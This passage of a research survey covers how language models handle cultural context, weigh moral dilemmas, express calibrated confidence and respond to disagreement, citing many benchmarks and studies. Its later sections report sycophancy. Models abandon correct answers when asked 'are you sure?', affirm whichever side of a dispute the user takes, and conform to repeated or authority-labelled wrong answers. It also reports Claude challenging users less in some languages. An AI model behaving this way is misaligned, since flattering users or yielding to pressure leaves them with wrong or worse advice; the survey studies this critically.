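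The models mostly mentioned countries where the language of the question is official. Such countries accounted for 43 per cent (Command R) to 78 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of references. Among other countries, the models mentioned Japan most often, about 13,300 times, followed by the United States with 9,500 mentions. India and China had under 4,000 each. Five models mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two equally often.

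The title overstates Japan's lead. Mentions of the United States in answers to English questions don't count towards its total, because English is an official language there, but Japan's total includes 2,893 mentions in English. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan had about 10,400 mentions and the United States 8,800. Each country led in eleven of these languages.

DeepSeek V3.1 matched American survey values more closely than any other model, yet DeepSeek V3.2 named Japan twice as often as the United States, which complicates the claim that models are simply Western. The first measure is about whose values a model's answers resemble, and the second is about which places it chooses as examples. A model that picks Japan to illustrate tea ceremonies isn't reasoning from a Japanese perspective. The choice may just reflect how often foreigners write about Japan, which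 would make the preference partly Western too.

The topic also matters. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that the United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy. *Location Not Found* (2026) asked questions that named no location, such as "What is my international phone code?" It found that models defaulted to the United States most on government and language, and rarely on leisure and culture. When several countries shared a language, models favoured the most populous. A Spanish speaker in Uruguay may therefore get an answer about another Spanish-speaking country.

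Both studies found that post-training makes the concentration worse. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. Six of the post-trained versions mentioned more countries than their base models did, but seven spread their mentions less evenly, with more going to Japan and the United States. For four OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate stages, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Base models aren't built to answer questions, so some of the difference may come from the style of the replies. But the OLMo results suggest that a fairly small set of examples can narrow what a model learned from a much larger body of text.

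### Other people's minds and words

Culture also affects how people infer what others are thinking. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make these inferences, using 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 pictures of rituals, gatherings and everyday encounters. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and people checked them. The best of ten open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 93.9 per cent, close to the 98.3 per cent that people scored on a sample. Questions about false beliefs were the hardest, with scores between 19 and 83 per cent.

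The high scores are weaker evidence of cultural reasoning than they seem, because the best models scored almost as well without the images. On one part of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.7 per cent with the images and 94.6 per cent without them. Human checkers had removed undignified portrayals of people, so a model could often guess the right answer by choosing the most positive description. Many questions also state the relevant norm, so they test whether a model can apply a rule it has been given.

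Models were highly accurate on Colombia and France, but InternVL-3.5's accuracy fell to between 70 and 75 per cent on Argentina and Russia. This comparison used only 83 pictures across many countries, so a few unusual pictures could explain a gap between countries.

The words "this" and "that" allow a more precise test. For *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) asked 160 English speakers and 160 Chinese speakers to imagine themselves in short scenes. In one, the participant is Ava, who stands at one end of a long table with Irie at the other. There are three plates of fruit on the table, one near each of them and one in the middle. One of them says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate", and the other does. The participant is then asked which plates are left.

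The table gives the percentage of answers that treat the far plate, the one near Irie, as eaten. If Ava says "that plate" or Irie says "this plate", the far plate is the obvious one.

| | Ava says "that": English | Ava says "that": Chinese | Irie says "this": English | Irie says "this": Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.5 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 38 | 70 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 20 | 62 | 0 |
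| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 62 | 40 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

English speakers were more certain what "that" meant when they were speaking, but over a third kept to their own viewpoint when Irie spoke. Chinese speakers switched to Irie's viewpoint more easily, but split almost evenly on what *nà*, the Chinese "that", meant. Wang and colleagues link this to a Chinese style of communication that relies more on shared context, but their data can't separate that explanation from a difference in how the two languages use these words.

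They conclude that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English way in both languages. Their own figures suggest that some models did respond to the language, but that none reproduced the differences between speakers of the two languages. Gemini's answers were almost the same in both languages, while Claude's changed a great deal, in one case in the opposite direction to people's. GPT-5.1's answers moved in the same direction as people's, though each of its figures rests on only 50 answers.

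The models also often answered that all three plates were left, which almost no people did. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand that "this" and "that" exclude each other. But somebody has eaten one of the plates, so the answer is wrong whichever plate the speaker meant. It may instead reflect confusion about the puzzle, or it may mean that any of the three could be left.

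### How the language of the prompt changes answers

Prompt language made a large difference to scores on taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated their scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English version hardly changed either model's score. A likely reason is that a Persian prompt makes the model continue the way Persian texts usually do, and in those texts an employee who is offered coffee turns it down.

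The local language isn't always better. Translating survey questions didn't help the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, though it usually helped later ones. Al Nazi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models did worse on questions about local subjects in the local language than in English. Perhaps models recall more facts in English but pick up manners from the local language. If so, the council might do best to ask about Iranian history in English but draft its reply to the café owner in Persian.

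The language of a prompt also affects models differently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how individualist or group-minded three models' advice was. All three models' advice changed a lot when the user named a country. Writing in the local language made Claude's advice more group-minded and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's advice followed the stated country regardless of the language.

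The effect also appears outside experiments. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages, all about questions with no single right answer. A Claude model labelled the values expressed in each conversation. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

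Anthropic doesn't know what causes this. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked less well in languages with less data. These explanations call for opposite responses. A warmer tone in Hindi might be good manners, but if it leads Claude to leave out a flaw in the user's plan that it would mention in Russian, Hindi speakers are getting worse advice.

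### Judging the reasons a model gives

Most of these studies use a country or a language as a stand-in for a culture, which Fernandez de Landa and colleagues acknowledge is an oversimplification. In the taarof study, for example, heritage speakers scored 22 points lower than native speakers, although the two groups share a language. Even native speakers departed from the expected answer about one time in five, so knowing the café owner's nationality isn't enough to tell whether his refusal is ritual.

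*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) makes the deeper criticism that culture is something people do together, not a stock of facts, and that a system which learns from descriptions of customs can learn only stereotypes. The rule that an Iranian guest refuses twice and accepts the third time is one such description. It is useful to a visitor, but guests adjust it to the host, the occasion and how hungry they are. A benchmark that marks every departure from the rule as an error would penalise a model whose answers reflect these adjustments.

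Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose judging the reasons a model gives instead of checking its answer against a key. They take the idea from literary scholarship, where two critics can disagree about a story and still recognise that both have argued well. Their example is a story by Karen Blixen in which old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". The image may point to her approaching death, and it may also be a gentle joke about a practical woman inspecting heaven. A good answer could use details from the story to defend either reading or both.

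Experts would make three separate judgements. The first is whether the answer contains plain errors, such as invented evidence. The second is how well it connects accurate evidence to its interpretation and deals with alternatives. The third is how plausible each expert finds the interpretation, with disagreements recorded rather than averaged. The experts would then challenge the model's claims to see whether it revises weak ones and keeps sound ones.

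The proposal fits taarof well. A model advising the official could point out that the café owner has refused only once and was speaking to someone in authority, and add that a second refusal with a practical reason would make it more likely that he meant it. Iranian readers could rate that argument even if they disagreed about whether he meant it. The proposal would also expose a model that approves of anything traditional, because such a model would have no good reason to give when the younger relatives stay in their seats.

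Hershcovich and colleagues have not yet tested whether experts can make these judgements reliably. The method is expensive, and experts' own conventions can exclude other perspectives. A model's stated reasons may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so a good explanation is evidence about the advice but not necessarily about the model's reasoning. Good advice may be enough for the official, since the next step is to make the offer again anyway.

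## Can models weigh conflicting perspectives and reach a judgment?

The council's last task is to recommend a decision that takes everyone's position into account, which is harder than listing the positions. Suppose it wants to close one shopping street to cars from ten in the morning. The shopkeeper needs her delivery van, a resident with limited mobility needs a taxi to her door, the café owner wants room for more tables, and the families in the flats upstairs want cleaner air.

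Weighing perspectives starts with checking which interests conflict. The shopkeeper's van comes at nine, so the closure doesn't affect it. The resident can't walk from the nearest open road, so the closure is a serious problem for her. The café owner could put his extra tables round the corner, but the resident has no other way to get home, so her claim is stronger. The council might therefore close the street but let taxis through for residents with a permit, though the café and air quality would suffer somewhat. A well-reasoned recommendation would also include who loses by it and what would change it, such as permit traffic so heavy that the street is no longer quiet.

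In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the result.

### Recognising when someone is torn

A good adviser also has to notice when the considerations don't settle the matter. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 345 dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, in which lives or large sums of money may be at stake. Each dilemma comes with eleven descriptions of a "Character A" who holds particular values. GPT-4o drafted the descriptions and people corrected them. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" when asked whether the character would find a certain action acceptable.

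One dilemma is whether to debit a bank customer's account without consent when Carole will otherwise lose her job. A character who cares only about consent would say no without discomfort. One who also cares about Carole's job but puts consent first would say no with some discomfort. For a character who gives both equal weight, the right answer is "ambiguous", and Lee and colleagues call this an ambivalent case. The question has a correct answer even if the dilemma doesn't, because the ambivalence is the character's.

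The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the second and third kinds of character. Guessing would score 33.

| Model | Reasons at length first | Torn, but puts one value first | Evenly torn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 92.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 95.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 93.9 | 49.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 95.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 91.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 94.5 | 36.8 |
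| DeepSeek 3.1 | yes | 97.0 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-123B | no | 85.2 | 62.9 |

None of the fourteen models did well on both clear-cut and ambivalent cases. DeepSeek 3.1 had the highest score on clear-cut cases and the lowest on ambivalent ones, while Mistral-123B was best on ambivalent cases and weaker on clear-cut ones. Lee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. It may partly reflect how readily a model answers "ambiguous", since a model that never did so could get every clear-cut case right and every ambivalent one wrong. Averaging the two scores, as with the Persian customs, limits such a model to 50. DeepSeek 3.1 averages 55 and GPT-5 averages 60, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Mistral-123B average 73 and 74.

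GPT-5 evidently detects the conflict, since it correctly predicted discomfort 98.6 per cent of the time when a character put one value first but still cared about the other. But it wrongly predicts that a torn person will choose one side.

Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. If two options are equally good, a person may choose either, so a character torn evenly between them might well call the action acceptable. But people seem to interpret the question as intended. Three annotators who didn't know the expected answers agreed with each other almost perfectly, and two others scored 92.8 per cent overall on a sample of 50 dilemmas. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 88.9 per cent overall.

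Other characters change their minds, including one type who used to favour one side but now gives both equal weight. Models were on average 43 points less accurate about this character's current view than about the earlier one, and Lee and colleagues conclude that models struggle with changed values. However, the right answer about the current view is always "ambiguous", so this may be mostly the same weakness again. When a character's values were challenged but didn't change, the four reasoning models lost only 4 to 14 points.

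A model's default preferences can also limit how far it adopts another perspective. Across the models tested for this, the more strongly a model favoured a value by default, the less a character description moved it towards the opposing one. The correlation was weak overall (−0.24) and, within model families, significant only for Qwen and Llama. Models were also less accurate when asked what they would do as the character than when asked what Character A would think.

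### Does training on questions with one right answer cause this?

Lee and colleagues report that, within a model family, models that reason at length do better on clear-cut cases and generally worse on ambivalent ones. The table supports the finding on clear-cut cases. The finding on ambivalent cases depends mostly on GPT-5, because Qwen's drop was under two points and Claude improved slightly. Each pair also spans two generations of models, so the difference may not come from reasoning. The other models also reasoned, because Lee and colleagues had every model explain itself before answering, but they wrote less, about 140 tokens (words or parts of words) on average compared with 670.

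There is still a plausible reason to expect the effect. Reasoning models are trained heavily on maths and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. If a model is 55 per cent sure of one answer, giving that answer earns the reward 55 per cent of the time, while saying "it could go either way" never earns it. This training teaches a model to finish with a definite answer however uncertain its reasoning was.

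Qwen3-32B's response to the bank dilemma fits this account. It wrote that "maybe the answer is no" but that the character might "see it as a necessary evil". It then answered no, although the character was evenly torn. Lee and colleagues found that early commitment (favouring a side too soon) and overcommitment (sticking with that side regardless) were more common in failed reasoning than in successful reasoning. Checking one's work and reasoning backwards from a goal help in maths, but here they were less common when models got the answer right.

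But the training explanation doesn't account for Claude 4 Sonnet, which presumably had similar training, or for GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 26 per cent on ambivalent cases even though it isn't a reasoning model. Comparing one model before and after it is trained on checkable problems would test the explanation better.

### Balanced answers and one-sided verdicts

The role a model is given also affects whether it takes sides. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. They gave these to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles:

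- As answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As judge, it read a short case for each side, written by another copy of itself. It either picked a winner or declared a tie, or else gave each case a score from 0 to 10.
- As debater, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The models were generally most neutral when answering questions. They took sides much more often when they compared two cases directly, and usually did so after debates as well. Results were more mixed when they scored the cases separately. Models mostly became less neutral on controversial and subjective questions, but more neutral on ambiguous stories. When Radharapu and colleagues swapped in different debaters, the judge's rate of ties hardly changed, which suggests that the rate depended more on the judge than on the arguments.

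For the council, this means a model that tells residents the closure is debatable may still favour one side when it ranks their submissions. Developers also use model judges to train other models, so a judge that regularly prefers one side of an open question could train that preference into a model that is supposed to be neutral.

The comparison has some weaknesses. A judge may prefer one essay because it is better argued, without taking a side on the issue. The measures of neutrality also differ, since one requires giving two essays exactly the same score out of ten and the other requires choosing "debatable" from a list. And the answerers' neutrality depended partly on the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues didn't offer GPT-4o a neutral option, it often picked a side. They also accept that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement.

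The results fit those from CLASH. Post-training teaches assistants not to take sides when a user asks about a controversy. That seems to be a rule about how an assistant should talk, and a model can follow it without being able to identify whether two considerations are evenly balanced.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Since thoughtful people can reach different verdicts on a dilemma, some researchers score the reasoning rather than the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral scenarios, which range from whether to force yourself to eat a friend's unappealing meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, one per scenario, each with at least 20 criteria weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A judge model, GPT-oss-120b, checks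 which criteria the reasoning meets.

The criteria fall into five groups. On average, the fourteen models satisfied 81.1 per cent of those on avoiding harmful advice, 53.6 per cent on clear reasoning, 52.7 per cent on identifying considerations and 50.1 per cent on practical help. They did worst, at 47.9 per cent, on "logical process", the group closest to weighing, which covers explaining how considerations interact and justifying trade-offs. Claude models did particularly badly on practical help, and the researchers found that these models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" in their reasoning instead of concrete steps.

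These scores are based on the models' reasoning before they answered, which for closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5 is usually a generated summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26.9 per cent on logical process, compared with 65.1 for the open Qwen3-235B, may therefore partly reflect what the summary left out. Longer reasoning also has more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why the smallest model scored highest in three of the model families. The high-quality analyses of about 500 words that experts wrote for the MoReBench team also fell well short of full marks, averaging 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

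Zhu and Lazar argue that the rubrics make models look worse than they are. They asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. Those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88 and 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only about 70. But writing a rubric tests the first two abilities, not weighing. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, covered 86 per cent, while its ordinary answers scored 53.5, so listing what a good answer should contain is easier than writing one.

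The models' rubrics also had more than twice as many unmatched criteria as the philosophers' rubrics did. Nearly half of the models' extra criteria were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, which would be good advice in almost any case. The philosophers more often added effects on careers, reputations and institutions. A council needs that kind of detail because it can't weigh a resident's access against café tables without knowing what each side would lose.

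Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of MoReBench's criteria were too narrow. The experts were asked to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria failed this requirement, and it rewrote those with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but it is weaker evidence that models reason well, because the small Gemma 3 4B now scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems more likely that the new rubric is too easy to tell them apart than that a model with 4 billion parameters weighs moral considerations about as well as one of the strongest models of early 2026. Two of the thirteen models had also helped to rewrite the criteria. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation follows from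 the model's weighing of considerations.

### Does the reasoning affect the decision?

A model could get even a perfect rubric score by imitation. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. They call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the problem as the possibility that a model copies the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues recommend both tests that try to confirm a model's apparent competence and adversarial tests that try to break it.

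One way to do this is to change the case and see what happens to the decision. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) proposes measuring both whether a system changes its judgment when something relevant changes and whether it resists irrelevant pressure. Suppose the council learns that the resident's building has a second entrance on an open road. This makes the case for taxi permits much weaker, so the recommendation should change. It should not change if the café owner merely rewrites his letter in a sadder tone. Testing only one of these would be misleading, because a model that never changes its judgment would pass the second test and one that always does would pass the first.

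The evidence on irrelevant changes is mixed so far. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that morally irrelevant noise changed how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but had much less effect on what those features meant. Zhu and Lazar cite another 2026 study in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. If both results hold for the same models, the models may identify the relevant features but weigh them inconsistently, though the studies used different methods.

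Most dilemmas also make the model's task easier by pointing out what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Discerning What Matters* and add a skill that rubrics easily miss, recognising when more information is needed. In the street example, a good adviser would ask about other entrances before recommending anything.

### How psychologists score wise reasoning

Psychologists who measure wisdom have worked on a similar problem for decades, because wise people also disagree about what to do. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, in which people think aloud about a short problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Raters score how much people know about the facts and about how to handle such problems. They also score sensitivity to context, plural values and uncertainty, which are part of the Berlin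 model's definition of wisdom.

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist and one of Johnson's co-authors on wise machines, uses social and political conflicts to study how people reason. According to The Financial Gazette, participants think aloud about a dilemma while psychologists rate how far they recognise the limits of their knowledge, expect that things may change, consider several perspectives, look for compromise and try to resolve the conflict. Other studies use written reflections. Someone who writes "my colleague was lazy and I was right to complain" would score low, while someone who writes "I didn't know what else she was dealing with, and we might have split the work differently" would score higher on humility, perspective-taking and compromise, even if both complained to the manager.

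Language models can help with the scoring. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with expert coders at scoring 347 adults' reflections on a workplace conflict, and reported robust results. Johnson and colleagues propose scoring models' answers the same way, using new and detailed scenarios. Human raters would score the answers, or other models could if their scores agreed with the humans'. The scenarios would include problems that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

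A high score on such a test would be hard to interpret, because post-training already teaches models to sound humble and balanced, and wording alone could account for much of the score. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025), for example, measures humility in people's speech partly by phrases such as "I might be wrong" and "it depends", and perspective-taking by phrases such as "from another point of view". These phrases may be informative about people, since only some people use them, but they are much less informative about a chatbot that uses them in nearly every answer.

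Questionnaires have the same problem. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (2026) gave models and human experts a self-report scale of intellectual humility along with cases to assess. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, and the models' scores varied much less. But higher humility scores weren't associated with more consistent decisions in either group, so a model can describe itself as humble without making more consistent decisions. Because the scale relies on self-description, this result doesn't show that rated reflections would fail too.

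Models' choices can also differ from how they talk about ethics. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) found that models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were erudite and cautious, and attributed most of their reasoning to social contracts and universal ethical principles. The researchers then made them choose one of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat. Seven of the eight left out either the artist or the elderly grandmother, usually because they judged that person less useful for survival. Most people wouldn't expect this from a reasoner that puts universal principles first, though it may be a defensible choice in an emergency. The study's dilemmas are also famous, so a model can repeat a well-known discussion without weighing anything.

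For now, a high wisdom score would be better evidence of a model's style than of its wisdom. Psychologists' criteria could still be useful if raters applied them to a model's answers to two versions of a case. For example, a model might recommend the taxi permits but write that it could be wrong about how far the resident can walk. A rater could then give the model a report that she manages the distance easily, and check whether it still recommends the permits.

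## Do models know the limits of their own view?

Suppose the model gives the council a 90 per cent probability that the resident can't walk from the nearest open road. Before relying on that figure, the council should find out how often the model is right when it gives a probability of 90 per cent, and whether it gives lower probabilities when it is wrong. Researchers can measure both on questions with known answers.

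### Calibration and sensitivity

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. An error of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

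Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

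A model can do well on calibration but badly on separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that gives every answer 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its calibration error is 0, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the mistakes. Another model is right 80 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence in its right answers and 60 per cent in its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.16, yet a user who rechecks every answer below 95 per cent will catch every mistake.

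Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, or read the probability it assigns to its answer. Steyvers and Peters report that these probabilities usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does. Models also seem unlikely to express uncertainty, possibly because post-training rewards the answers people prefer, and people prefer confident ones.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

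A model that is good at a task has better evidence for both its answers and its confidence ratings. It may therefore have a higher AUC than a weaker model without being better at judging itself. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, which builds on a measure of skill called d′.

Suppose two models each read 1,000 letters about the street closure, half of them in favour and half against, and decide which side each letter is on. Then

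$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of supporting letters that the model labels as supporting, and $F$ is the share of opposing letters that it wrongly labels as supporting. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.841)=1$. If each model gets 84.1 per cent of both kinds of letter right, $H$ is 0.841, $F$ is 0.159, and $d'=1-(-1)=2$. A model that guessed would have a d′ of 0.

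Each model also marks every answer as high or low confidence:

| | Right answers marked high (of 841) | Wrong answers marked high (of 159) | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 500 | 57 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

An ideal observer uses all the evidence behind its answers when it rates its confidence in them. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings as the model. Model A's ratings are what we would expect from an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, which is also model A's real d′. Model B's real d′ is also 2, but the model marks more of its mistakes as high confidence, as an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is therefore 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B. If the council rechecked only the low-confidence letters, it would miss 23 mistakes by model A and 57 by model B, even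 though the models are equally accurate.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to three models. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The models judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each cell gives d′, then the ratio.

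| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24, 0.86 | 3.24, 0.69 | 3.27, 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31, 0.87 | 2.52, 0.65 | 2.30, 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84, 0.83 | 1.26, 0.71 | 1.24, 0.69 |

The first row is a real example of nearly equal skill but unequal self-knowledge. All three models had some insight into their own mistakes, but none reached a ratio of 1. GPT-5 judged itself about equally well on every task, while Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so one task is a poor guide to a model's general self-knowledge. DeepSeek ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5 with it, which may explain some of the difference between them.

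Correcting for skill can reverse a conclusion. Mistral had a higher ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative-sentence task, but a lower AUC, because Mistral's task was harder for it.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models act on uncertainty. On all three tasks, when the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk, GPT-5 required stronger evidence before giving it. The other models mostly shifted the same way, but less.

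Meta-d′ is designed for tasks with two possible answers. Cacioli argues that forcing it onto open questions pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge, and uses a different measure:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the model's confidence. Four small open models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. An earlier version of the study reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. That pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another after Cacioli found that the automatic scorer had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers. The scorer did not recognise correct answers inside longer sentences.

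### Tests that don't ask for a confidence rating

A model is trained on many descriptions of people being unsure, so it can sound uncertain without using any information about its own state. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't report how confident they are but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model with some self-knowledge should pass the teammate the questions it tends to get wrong. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier accuracy did not exceed 0.3 for any model. The correlation between the choices and the model's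 internal uncertainty was nearly 0.5 at best. Newer models generally did better, and the newest dated from August 2025.

Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate who had answered every question correctly. Ackerman suggests this may explain GPT-5's mediocre result. Such a model might have enough intellectual humility but lack epistemic deference, two of the six strategies that Johnson and colleagues list.

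The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. It tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In Ackerman's 2026 conference presentation, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both question sets in a way that simpler strategies, such as answering at random, couldn't explain. Other models did best at delegating, so the two games probably measure different skills.

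A model's internal confidence also appears to affect whether it answers a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to decline. A model's confidence the first time was a far better predictor of whether it would decline than other factors, including the question's difficulty. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers then strengthened or weakened an internal pattern of activity that distinguished confident answers from unsure ones. Strengthening it made the model decline less often, and weakening it had the opposite effect.

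This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the signal and the model's behaviour changed too. However, they derived the pattern by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in declining. The pattern may therefore partly represent the decision to answer, which would make it less surprising that strengthening it produced more answers.

Models' abilities to delegate and to state confidence seem to be linked. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B only on choices to answer or delegate also improved its confidence reports. Models' access to their own internal states is probably narrow, though, since *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* found that they could monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

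### Giving way to other people

Even a model whose confidence matches its accuracy may lose that confidence when someone disagrees. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, includes abandoning a right answer when a user objects, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls regressive sycophancy. In progressive sycophancy, the objection moves the model from a wrong answer to a right one. Both can come from the same tendency to give in, so a model may correct some of its answers without being able to tell which ones were wrong.

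Even very mild pressure can make models change their answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven classification tasks, changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" It also warns that each benchmark uses its own fixed wording for the objection, although the wording can change the result.

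When a dispute has no agreed answer, a sycophantic model sides with whoever is asking. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark, ELEPHANT, on which eleven models affirmed, in 48 per cent of cases, whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If the café owner and the resident each described their dispute to such a model, both might hear that they were right. Asking how confident the model was in its view would make little sense, because its view would depend on who had asked.

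Researchers disagree about what causes sycophancy. The same paper reports that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred in one of Anthropic's datasets, which suggests that preference training encourages sycophancy. An early study also found sycophancy in models that had not had this training, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

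Groups can have a stronger effect than a single user. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed models the answers of several peers. Unanimous wrong peers swayed models from right answers much more than unanimous correct peers swayed them from wrong ones. Models also moved towards the answers of peers labelled as authorities, whether or not those peers were right.

Some of this effect occurs without a group. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer in the prompt changed models' answers 91.6 per cent of the time when it appeared without a named speaker, compared with 51.3 per cent when it came from one named speaker and 62.7 per cent when it came from six. A council that gives a model a pile of letters therefore can't assume that the number of writers persuaded the model, which may just have been responding to repeated text.

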